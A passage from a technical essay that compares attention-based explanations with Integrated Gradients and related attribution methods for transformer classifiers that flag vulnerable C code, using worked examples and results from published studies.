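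The comparison is not entirely even, because they rescaled the norms to lie between 0 and 1 and then applied the same threshold of 0.3, which may select a different number of pairs. They also used CodeBERT before any fine-tuning, so their results concern how well it captures syntax, not how it predicts vulnerabilities. A long vector also may not influence the label, because later layers may not use its direction or another token's vector may cancel it.

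### Delimiters, start tokens and early tokens

Softmax forces every row of attention weights to sum to 1, even when no token has useful information to contribute. In BERT, much of the spare weight goes to the start token, the separator and punctuation. Researchers call tokens that collect weight this way attention sinks. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this reading, since a large weight on a near-zero vector barely changes the output. Effective attention also supports it, because the separator's peak disappears there.

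CodeBERT shows the same pattern. Saad and Sharma found that its start token receives the highest average attention in layers 2 to 4, that attention to the end token peaks in layers 5 to 7, and that the start token's share then rises until layer 10. Measured by norms, both tokens contribute less than identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions.

Line scores can leave out the start and end tokens, but punctuation is harder to exclude. About half the tokens in `greet` are punctuation, such as brackets, commas and semicolons, and one that receives spare attention raises the score of its whole line. Brunner and colleagues found that the sharp peak of attention on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 of BERT is irrelevant to the output, but this may not hold for code. Saad and Sharma found that special symbols in CodeBERT contribute more than the start and end tokens even when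 measured by norms, perhaps because a bracket in code carries more structure than a comma in English.

Decoder models, the type behind most large language models, add a bias of their own. Each position there can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the first token can receive attention from every position and the last token only from itself. Suppose a head divides its attention equally among all visible tokens. In an input of $n$ tokens, token $j$ then receives

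$$\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

With 100 tokens, this gives 5.19 for the first token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last. A column sum would therefore rank the opening lines of every function first, even though the head gives equal weight to all the tokens available to it. LOVA avoids this because it uses only the last token's attention. It also subtracts the base prompt's values, which should cancel most of the attention a sink receives regardless of the prompt.

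### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens, and the mixture may differ from layer to layer. Brunner and colleagues therefore criticise methods that add up the attention to one position over several layers.

The older experiments suggest that much of the problem comes from mixing information between words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace also tested models that process each word separately before that layer. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that without prior mixing, attention ranks words about as well as gradients do, or better. The problem in their other models may therefore come less from the weights themselves than from displaying them over the original words.

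Brunner and colleagues' measurements of transformers are fairly reassuring. A token's own contribution to the vector at its position shrinks with every layer but usually remains the largest single contribution, and most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. Scores for whole lines should tolerate this local mixing better than token scores do, because credit that moves from `strcpy` to `buf` on line 3 stays on line 3. But line scores don't help when information moves between lines, and many vulnerabilities involve such connections, for instance between the declaration of a buffer and the call that overflows it.

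Reading only the first layer would avoid mixing, but at the cost of all context.

### No sign and no class

Attention weights are never negative, and the model computes them before it produces a label, so the same weights would have to explain both "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". Suppose a safer version of `greet` checks the length of `name` before copying it. A competent classifier should attend to that check, and the check should lower the probability of "vulnerable". If the classifier flags the function anyway, the check may have a high attention score and so appear to be a reason for the verdict.

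Vashishth and colleagues observed in a film-review classifier that attention weights don't show whether a word counted for or against the label. In a review that called a film great but regretted that it was not available on home video, the three highest weights fell on "great", which supports a positive label, and on "too" and "bad", which support a negative one. Someone reading a film review can tell which label each word supports, but a developer looking at a function that might contain an overflow often can't tell whether a highlighted line counted for or against the label.

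### Long lines

If attention is uniform, so that every token gives equal weight to every token, including itself, summed scores rank lines only by their number of tokens. If each name and symbol in `greet` counts as one token, except `strcpy`, which counts as two, the lines have 9, 6, 8, 5 and 1 tokens. The ranking is then lines 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, which puts the vulnerable line, line 3, second without using any information about the bug or the classifier.

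Real attention isn't uniform, but ranking lines by token count may still do well on real code. Lines with function calls or conditions tend to be longer than closing braces and simple declarations, and security fixes may also change them more often. The attention weights add only the margin by which their ranking beats a length-only control, which ranks lines by token count under the same evaluation. Fu and Tantithamthavorn did not report this control for LineVul, and neither did *Explaining CodeBERT's prediction for Vulnerability Detection using Markov chain and Integrated Gradient* (Rahman and Sharmin, 2022), a project report that tests another way of scoring lines.

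Rahman and Sharmin removed the most direct form of the bias by averaging the token scores in each line instead of adding them. Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, faced a similar problem when they compared types of tokens in models that document, repair or translate code. Their Java documentation data contained 12,991 tokens from method names and 446,419 in a residual category, mostly punctuation and constants. They divided each category's total attention by its number of tokens, since the residual category might otherwise have scored highest just because of its size.

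Averaging pushes short lines to both extremes of the ranking, because an average over two tokens varies more than an average over twenty. A short line would rank near the top if it contained a brace that served as an attention sink. With the token scores invented earlier for `greet`, averaging improves the ranking by moving line 2 ahead of line 1, while line 3 stays first. On a longer function, averaging could improve or worsen the ranking, so averaged scores also need a length control.

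### Rollout and start-token attention

Most repairs change how a token gets its score and leave the step from tokens to lines alone. They therefore don't settle the problem of long lines, but they do address three of the other objections:

| Method | Includes value vectors | Follows mixing across layers | Depends on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | no | yes | no |
| Start-token attention | no | no | no |
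| Attention times gradient, in one layer | yes | no | yes |
| AttnLRP | yes | yes | yes |

Attention rollout traces attention back through the layers to the original tokens. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$. A transformer layer also adds a token's old vector to the output of its attention heads, so rollout mixes each matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which represents a token keeping its own information. It then multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

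$$R=\prod_{l=L}^{1}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)}+\tfrac{1}{2}I\right)$$

The start token's row of $R$ gives the token scores. Suppose that in the last layer the start token gives 0.1 of its attention to `strcpy`, 0.8 to `buf` and 0.1 to `name`, and that the averaged weights of the layer below are those in the three-token table from the previous section. Half of each score stays with its token, and the lower layer's weights redistribute the other half. The score of `strcpy` rises to 0.315, that of `buf` falls to 0.585, and that of `name` stays at 0.1. The score of `strcpy` rises because `buf` already contained information from `strcpy`.

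Rollout accounts for mixing but still has the other weaknesses. It ignores value vectors, so it passes attention through sinks as if they supplied information. It also assumes an equal split between old and new information, whatever the actual sizes of the two vectors. Multiplying many such matrices tends to make the rows of the product alike, so the start token's row may mostly reflect which tokens attract attention in general.

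Start-token attention is simpler because it uses only the start token's row of attention weights in the last layer. *LeanCode* prefers it to DietCode's averages because the classifier computes its decision from the start token's output alone. In code search, where a model judges whether a function matches a description, the same word tended to receive high start-token attention in a method signature, function call or return statement, but little in a condition.

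LeanCode used these scores to shorten code, and with CodeBERT its search results were up to 60% better than DietCode's. That improvement isn't due to start-token attention alone, because LeanCode also averages a token's scores separately for each type of statement. LeanCode's margin over SlimCode, which ranks tokens by hand-written rules and doesn't use attention, was at most 16%. The scores are also averages over training data, so they don't explain individual predictions. If start-token attention were used to score lines, mixing would still be a problem, and it would be at its most severe because the vectors entering the last layer have already passed through eleven others.

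### Attention combined with gradients

Gradients can make attention scores specific to a class. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a hybrid method that computes the gradient of the output with respect to every attention weight, sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies the rest by their corresponding weights. A large weight then counts only if increasing it would raise the score of the chosen class.

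The gradient also brings the value vector back in. A head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$, so if $y$ is the score of the class and $g_i$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to that output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{i,j}} = g_i\cdot v_j$$

The dot product depends on both the length and the direction of $v_j$, whereas the norm measures only its length. In the last layer, $g_i$ is zero for every token except the start token, so irrelevant rows drop out without a special rule. However, discarding negative values also discards the evidence against the class, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the actual weights.

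*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with rollout. The method weights each layer's relevance scores by the attention gradients, drops the negative results, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies across layers. It also keeps only heads that follow particular grammatical relations or usually attend to a fixed relative position. On English text, it beat eight other methods at finding tokens whose removal lowers the model's confidence, by about 3.6% on classification tasks. C has no direct counterpart to grammatical relations such as that between a verb and its subject, so a version for code would have to select heads differently.

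Rahman and Sharmin built a hybrid for CodeBERT. They take the start token's attention in the last layer and trace it down through the earlier layers, using the same half-and-half step as rollout. They describe this as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. They then multiply each token's result by its Integrated Gradients score, which makes the final scores depend on the class and is meant to reduce noise from the tracing.

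They fine-tuned CodeBERT on functions from Devign and BigVul, labelled the lines that a fix had removed or altered, and tested on 865 vulnerable functions:

| Method | Top-10 Accuracy | Average false alarms before the first labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 65.66% | 8.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 63.09% | 8.98 |
| DeepLift | 62.81% | 9.01 |
| Gradient | 56.19% | 9.43 |

The hybrid found a labelled line in about 22 more functions than Integrated Gradients alone, a gap small enough that chance could account for much of it. The table also has no row for traced attention alone, so it is unclear whether the hybrid needs Integrated Gradients or whether attention would do nearly as well without it.

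### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's score for one class and passes it backwards until it reaches the input tokens. At each step, a unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For a linear layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, Song and colleagues give a rule of the form

$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

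If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.9, they receive relevances of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3. The method preserves the total of 0.9, which is called conservation. Song and colleagues restrict the sums to positive contributions, which loses the sign.

Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers from 2024, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If $O=AV$ is a head's output and $p$ numbers its dimensions, the attention weight $A_{i,j}$ receives

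$$R(A_{i,j})=\sum_p \frac{A_{i,j}V_{j,p}}{2\,O_{i,p}}\,R(O_{i,p})$$

and the values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over $i$ instead of $p$. A small constant in the denominator keeps the fraction stable when $O_{i,p}$ is close to zero.

The example shows the effect if its value norms, 0.1, 2 and 1, are treated as one-dimensional values. In the row of `strcpy`, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the products are 0.06, 0.6 and 0.1. `buf` accounts for 79% of the relevance, `name` for 13% and `strcpy` for 8%, although `strcpy` has the largest attention weight.

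The half that goes to the attention weights continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. If $z_j$ is a score before the softmax and $s_j$ the resulting weight, AttnLRP uses

$$R(z_j)=z_j\left(R(s_j)-s_j\sum_k R(s_k)\right)$$

The subtraction is needed because raising one score lowers all the other weights. A token can therefore receive relevance for shifting attention to other tokens, even if its own value vector adds little. The propagation continues down to the embeddings, so the final scores belong to input tokens and not to positions that already mix information from several tokens.

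AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass and no baseline input, so it keeps two practical advantages of raw attention. It lacks the directness that made attention attractive, because its scores depend on rules that someone had to choose. The equal division between weights and values is a convention, and a different division could rank the lines differently for the same model and code.

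## The case for Integrated Gradients

AttnLRP needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) instead developed Integrated Gradients (IG) by listing properties that any attribution should have, which they call axioms, and looking for a method that satisfies them. They did this because tests of attributions are hard to interpret. If deleting the highest-scoring part of an input changes the output little, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data.

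### Saturated outputs

In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its coefficient times its value. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the gradient with respect to the feature times the feature's value. This product works badly when the output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input no longer change it, as when a classifier is almost certain that a function is vulnerable.

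Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

and think of it as a tiny classifier. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether two dangerous calls are present, and either call is enough for the verdict "vulnerable". The input (1, 1) contains both calls, and the baseline input (0, 0) contains neither. The output is 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline, so the two calls account for the whole verdict. At (1, 1), however, the sum is 2, far above the cap of 1, and a small change to either feature has no effect. Both gradients are zero, and so are both scores. Deleting one call at a time is just as misleading, because the other call keeps the output at 1.

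IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The points on this line are $(\alpha,\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the features at each point sum to $2\alpha$. This sum is below the cap until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, so the gradient for each feature is 1 before that point and 0 after it. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each feature moves a distance of 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals the rise in the output.

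### The formula and its axioms

For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature moves.

Plain gradients violate the sensitivity axiom, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. In the tiny classifier, going from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at (2, 0) is zero. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1, which is its average gradient along the path, 0.5, multiplied by its change of 2.

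Completeness is a stronger axiom that implies sensitivity. It requires the scores of all features to add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. IG satisfies it because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives the total change. A score of 0.2 therefore means that IG attributes a rise of 0.2 in the output to that feature. Attention received is not measured in units of the output, and its total depends only on the number of tokens.

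Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores, however differently their designers built them. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

An explanation method should give the same scores for two networks that always produce the same output. Consider the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their outputs are always equal, for example 1 at the input (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the two features scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLift, one of the methods that LineVul's attention scores beat, gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but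 2 and −1 in the second. Attention weights also fail this test, because an attention head can produce the same output from different weights, as Brunner and colleagues showed.

These three axioms still allow many ways of dividing the credit. Suppose the path for the tiny classifier first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $x_2$. The output reaches its cap before $x_2$ moves, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. This satisfies all three axioms but favours one of two interchangeable features. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives symmetric features equal scores.

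That proof does not cover methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole line. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature half, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". The same choice arises in code when two lines are dangerous only together, such as the declaration of a small buffer and an unchecked copy into it.

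*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four new sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies IG within a class of attribution methods. One set includes completeness and linearity. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. IG therefore has a mathematical justification that attention scores lack, but the justification is only as convincing as the axioms, and a proof can't show that they are the right ones for explaining a code classifier.

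### From an integral to a sum

For a transformer, nobody can work out the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points on the line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, the points for the tiny classifier are at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so each feature scores 0.4. More steps bring the total closer to the correct value of 1:

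| Steps | Score of each feature | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 25 | 0.480 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| 125 | 0.496 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

A single step uses only the gradient at the input itself and repeats the failure of plain gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation page gives 50 steps as the default. Captum also uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature by default. This rule spaces the points unevenly, weights them differently, and needs fewer of them when the gradient changes smoothly. Pintore and colleagues use the same rule for their code classifiers.

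### Applying it to code

Pixels can fade gradually to black, but no token lies halfway between `strcpy` and a padding token. The path for code therefore runs through the space of embeddings, where every point in between is a valid list of numbers even though it corresponds to no token. This is the usual form of Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG). For a CodeBERT classifier it works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline input of the same length as the real one. Common choices are a sequence of padding tokens and embeddings made up entirely of zeros.
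2. Look up the embeddings of both inputs. With 512 tokens and 768 numbers per token, the path has 393,216 coordinates.
3. At each step along the path, run the classifier and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every coordinate.
4. Average the gradients over the steps and multiply each average by the difference between the input and the baseline in that coordinate.
5. Add up the 768 results for each token, and then the token scores in each line.
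6. Compare the total with the actual difference between the two outputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. The choice of baseline affects the scores. For their translation model, they kept the start and end markers unchanged in the baseline. Doing the same for code is useful because a token that is identical in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, so the whole difference in the output is attributed to the function's tokens. Attention scores have no comparable way to keep credit away from the start token.

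The additions in step 5 preserve completeness, so the line scores also add up to the difference in the output. Using absolute values removes this property, so a line score no longer measures a share of the prediction.

Step 3 requires a choice of output, which can be the probability of "vulnerable" or a logit, the unbounded score that the final layer gives a class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so this difference is the natural alternative to the probability. If the difference rises from −3 at the baseline to 7 at the input, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.999. The stretch from 3 to 7 makes up 40% of the rise in the logit difference but only about 5% of the rise in the probability. Lines that have most of their effect in that stretch would therefore rank much higher with the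 logit difference than with the probability. Both choices satisfy completeness, each for its own output, so papers need to state which one they used.

The final check catches errors in the approximation. If the probability is 0.97 at the input and 0.04 at the baseline, the scores should add up to 0.93. A total of 0.80 means that the sum has too few steps. Captum can return the gap between the actual and expected totals, which it calls the convergence delta. A small gap shows that the approximation is accurate, but the check doesn't detect a badly chosen baseline.

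### A factor missing from a published formula

Pintore and colleagues give the general formula for IG correctly, but the one they print for their own token scores is

$$r_{l,i}=\sum_{k=1}^{s}w_k\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $s$ is the number of steps and $w_k$ is the weight of each. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is missing, in the journal version as well as the preprint. Without it, the result is only an average gradient. It measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in the token's embedding, and takes no account of how far the embedding actually moved.

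The omission can reverse the sign of a token's score. Suppose a token has two embedding coordinates that differ from the baseline by 2 and −1, with average gradients of 0.3 and −0.4. The token's score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 with the factor and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 without it. Omitting the factor also breaks completeness, and a start token that is identical in the input and the baseline can get a nonzero score.

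The sum of the gradients also depends on an arbitrary feature of the embeddings, the sign of each coordinate. If we reverse the sign of one coordinate for every token, and of the weights that multiply it, the classifier behaves the same. But the gradient for that coordinate changes sign, which changes the token's score when the score is the sum of the gradients. The product of the gradient and the difference from the baseline stays the same, because both change sign.

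Captum includes the factor unless the user turns it off. If Pintore and colleagues computed their scores with Captum's defaults, or with similar software, the mistake is only in the printed formula. This seems more likely, especially since their printed attention formula can't match their experiments either. The paper doesn't settle the question, so anyone relying on its IG results should check the code released with the preprint.

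### What the advocates claim

One practical advantage of IG is that its scores can be positive or negative, whereas attention weights are never negative. IG can give the length check in the safer version of `greet` a negative score if the check lowered the probability of "vulnerable". IG scores are also specific to a class. Since the two class probabilities add up to 1, each token's score for "not vulnerable" is the negative of its score for "vulnerable".

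Advocates also value Integrated Gradients for its connection to the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues object to using attention as an attribution because an input can also affect a prediction in other ways. In their example of an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one element at a time, information also travels through the network's memory. In a transformer, information also travels around the attention layers and through the feed-forward networks. The gradient of the output accounts for all these routes and for the value vectors.

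IG has helped researchers find real faults. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms. IG also revealed that a question classifier had come to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Both examples are persuasive because they concern what a model does, and in the first, inspecting the network confirmed the fault.

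IG can also be used to compare models when some of them have no attention weights. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose it for this reason in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, which tested eight models of code, two that read plain text and six that read syntax trees. Several of the eight had no attention weights. In one example, the models had to recognise a program that reverses the digits of a number. IG gave high scores to the tokens of the line that starts the loop for three of the four models that succeeded, and almost no score to that line for three of the four that failed. This is only one program, and the displayed scores can't show whether missing the loop caused the failures.

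A fair comparison also needs a baseline that is equally neutral for every model. Han and colleagues checked this for all-zero embeddings, but their evidence is mixed. In code search, the similarity between a query and the empty program should be close to zero. It averaged 0.00 for one model but 0.36 for the LSTM. For classification into 104 types of program, they used a chi-square test and found no sign that the outputs for the empty program were uneven. If they ran the test on probabilities instead of counts, it could not have detected unevenness, because even a model that put all its probability on one class would get a statistic of 103 with 103 degrees of freedom, which is far from significant.

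The method extends to large language models that classify code from a prompt. Hannan (2026), in *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, applied LIG to the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The prompt contained labelled example programs similar to the one under test. On four sets of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, 40% to 52% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens belonged to the examples. Fewer than 2%, or less than one token per prompt, were vulnerable tokens, even when the prediction was correct. The examples' share depends heavily on their length. If they filled 80% of a prompt, 40% to 52% would be less than their length alone would predict. Even so, LIG measured the influence of the examples and the code on the same scale, which is useful to anyone designing such a prompt.

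### Using the scores to clean a dataset

In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) used LIG to look for faults in LineVul and its training data. They retrained LineVul using the original train/test split of BigVul and got an F1 of 0.92, close to the published 0.91. The classifier correctly flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. For each of these 937, they computed LIG scores with Captum, added them up by line, and treated every line with a positive total as a reason for the prediction. They rejected Saliency and DeepLift because this approach needs both positive and negative scores, and those methods produced only positive ones on LineVul.

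Of the lines labelled vulnerable, 62% had a positive score. In 39% of the functions, at least one comment line also had a positive score. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a classifier shouldn't rely on them. Al Debeyan and colleagues then examined the scores by hand and concluded that LineVul had also learned from lines that manage memory or validate input but weren't vulnerable.

They changed the dataset in three ways. They added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples, which increased the number of safe functions by 5%. They deleted all comments. They then removed every vulnerable function that no longer differed from its repaired version, because the fix had changed only comments. After retraining, both measures improved:

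| BigVul version | Vulnerable functions | F1 | Labelled lines with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,900 | 0.92 | 62% |
| Cleaned | 7,716 | 0.96 | 68% |

Al Debeyan's doctoral thesis, *Towards robust software vulnerability detection* (Debeyan and Hall, 2025), puts the improved F1 at 97% in its abstract.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The main text says that 62% of the vulnerable lines contributed to the prediction and 38% did not. The abstract attributes 43% of the correct predictions to dataset biases, and the conclusion says the other 57% were based on vulnerable lines. The abstract and conclusion seem to count predictions, whereas the main text counts lines, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

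A larger problem is that 62% means little without the share of all lines that scored positive. If that share was 60%, vulnerable lines were barely more likely to score positive than lines overall, whereas if it was 20%, they were about three times as likely. Al Debeyan and colleagues don't report this share for LIG, before or after cleaning, so the rise to 68% could just mean that more lines of every kind scored positive.

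The comment figure has the same weakness. If each line had a 30% chance of a positive score, a function with four comment lines would have a 76% chance of at least one positive comment. Counting signs also treats a score of 0.001 like a score of 0.5. Completeness allows a better measure, the comments' net share of the rise in the output, which would have shown how heavily LineVul relied on comments.

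The improvement in F1 is easier to interpret, and it held up over ten runs. It still doesn't show that comments had misled the classifier, because Al Debeyan and colleagues made all three changes together. The third change removed 29% of the vulnerable functions, which were mislabelled or at least indistinguishable from their repaired versions by code alone. Removing them from the test set would raise F1 even if the classifier had learned nothing new. The paper says that all models ran on the same test set but also describes the 0.96 as a result on the cleaned dataset, so the size of this effect is unclear.

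They also examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed. In these functions, a positive score marks a line that supported the wrong answer, "not vulnerable". They identified CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens as the main cause of the misses. Replacing CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model for longer inputs, and doubling the limit to 1,024 raised the share of vulnerable functions found from 88% to 93%. LongCoder did not improve F1 on the cleaned dataset. LIG may have drawn their attention to the limit, but counting tokens would have revealed it too.

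They report that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines lie beyond the limit. Those lines can't have a score, so at that rate at most 31% of the vulnerable lines could have scored positive. The 62% must therefore exclude the truncated lines, or the correctly flagged functions must lose far fewer lines to truncation than BigVul's functions do overall.

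## Objections to Integrated Gradients, and the answers to them

An IG score measures a difference from the baseline input, so changing the baseline can change every score. For example, with the baseline (0, 0), the classifier $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ gave each dangerous call a score of 0.5 at the input (1, 1). If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first feature doesn't change along the path and scores 0. The second rises from 0 to 1, but the output is already at its cap, so the gradient is zero and it also scores 0. These scores are correct, because the output is 1 at both ends of the path and there is no difference to divide, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neither call matters.

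### What counts as "no code"

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate how the baseline changes IG scores, using simulated data in which one feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. IG gives this feature an average score of about 2 with a baseline of zero, and about 0 with the feature's mean as the baseline. Both results are right, because the zero baseline measures what the feature adds, while the mean baseline measures how far a case departs from the typical one.

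For a picture, black is a reasonable stand-in for absence. Code has several candidates, none of them as natural:

| Baseline | What the scores compare the function with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Padding tokens | A sequence of filler | The classifier normally ignores padding, so it never learned to read it as missing code |
| Mask tokens | A function with every token hidden | Pre-training hid only a small share of the tokens at a time |
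| Zero vectors | Tokens without content | The model may never have met such a vector |
| Average over several functions | Typical code | Tokens at the same position in two functions are unrelated |
| The repaired function | The same code without the bug | Someone must already know the fix |

Using the repaired function as the baseline would make any test of localisation circular. If the two versions line up token by token, unchanged tokens score exactly zero, so the highest scores can only fall on lines that the fix changed.

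Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, and also say that the prediction at a good baseline is neutral. For an image classifier with many classes, a black image can satisfy both requirements. With two classes they conflict, because a probability near zero for "vulnerable" is a confident prediction of "not vulnerable". Either way, the output at the baseline needs checking. If a sequence of padding tokens gets a probability of 0.90 and the real function gets 0.97, the line scores sum to only 0.07.

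Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters for three small language models that classify English film reviews. His main measure was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed. Replacing the padding baseline with mask tokens raised IG's comprehensiveness by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The test doesn't seem to have become easier, since the gradient multiplied by the input, a method without a baseline, scored about the same both times.

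Enguehard attributes the gain from the mask baseline to training. A padding vector is untrained and could by chance lie close to a meaningful word, whereas the mask vector was trained as a replacement for all kinds of words. CodeBERT also has a mask token, and it shares its architecture with RoBERTa, one of the three models tested. The LineVul paper doesn't state its baseline, so a poor one could account for part of LIG's twelve-point deficit against attention. This is a guess until someone repeats the comparison on code with several baselines.

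Most large language models have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask vector comes to represent missing information. The paper describes the whole path from mask to token as familiar to the model. This seems too strong, because a token in training is either masked or present, never a blend of the two.

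The choice of baseline also matters inside the network. *LIG* (2026) applies IG within individual transformer layers and tests a baseline that replaces each input token's vector with the vector of the token receiving the information. With this baseline, a token's contribution to itself is always zero, so the method has to estimate that contribution separately.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and ask researchers to report the ones they rely on, including the baseline and the path. Reporting them makes results reproducible but doesn't settle which baseline to use. A user can also compute the scores with two or three baselines and distrust the rank of any line of code that changes position between them.

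### Points on the path that match no code

Halfway between `strcpy` and a mask token lies a vector that the classifier never saw in training. Its gradient there may reflect nothing that it learned. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) builds the path for each word as follows:

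1. Find the word's nearest neighbours among the embeddings of the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the one that needs the least adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust every coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the current word and the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next one and add up the results.

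With a padding baseline, DIG beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and film-review dataset, and its interpolation points lay closer to real words. But the link between the two improvements is weak. The correlation between closeness to real words and one of the quality measures averaged 0.32 across the nine combinations, and for RoBERTa it was 0.00, −0.68 and 0.22 on the three datasets.

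Code may also be harder for DIG than film reviews. The nearest neighbour of `<` could well be `<=`, and that change can turn a safe loop into one that writes past the end of a buffer.

Enguehard locates the problem elsewhere. IG moves all words towards the baseline at once, so the sentences along the way can lose their meaning or acquire another. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text alone. These are the comprehensiveness results for RoBERTa, where higher is better:

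| Method | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.151 | 0.354 |
| DIG | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.153 | 0.223 |
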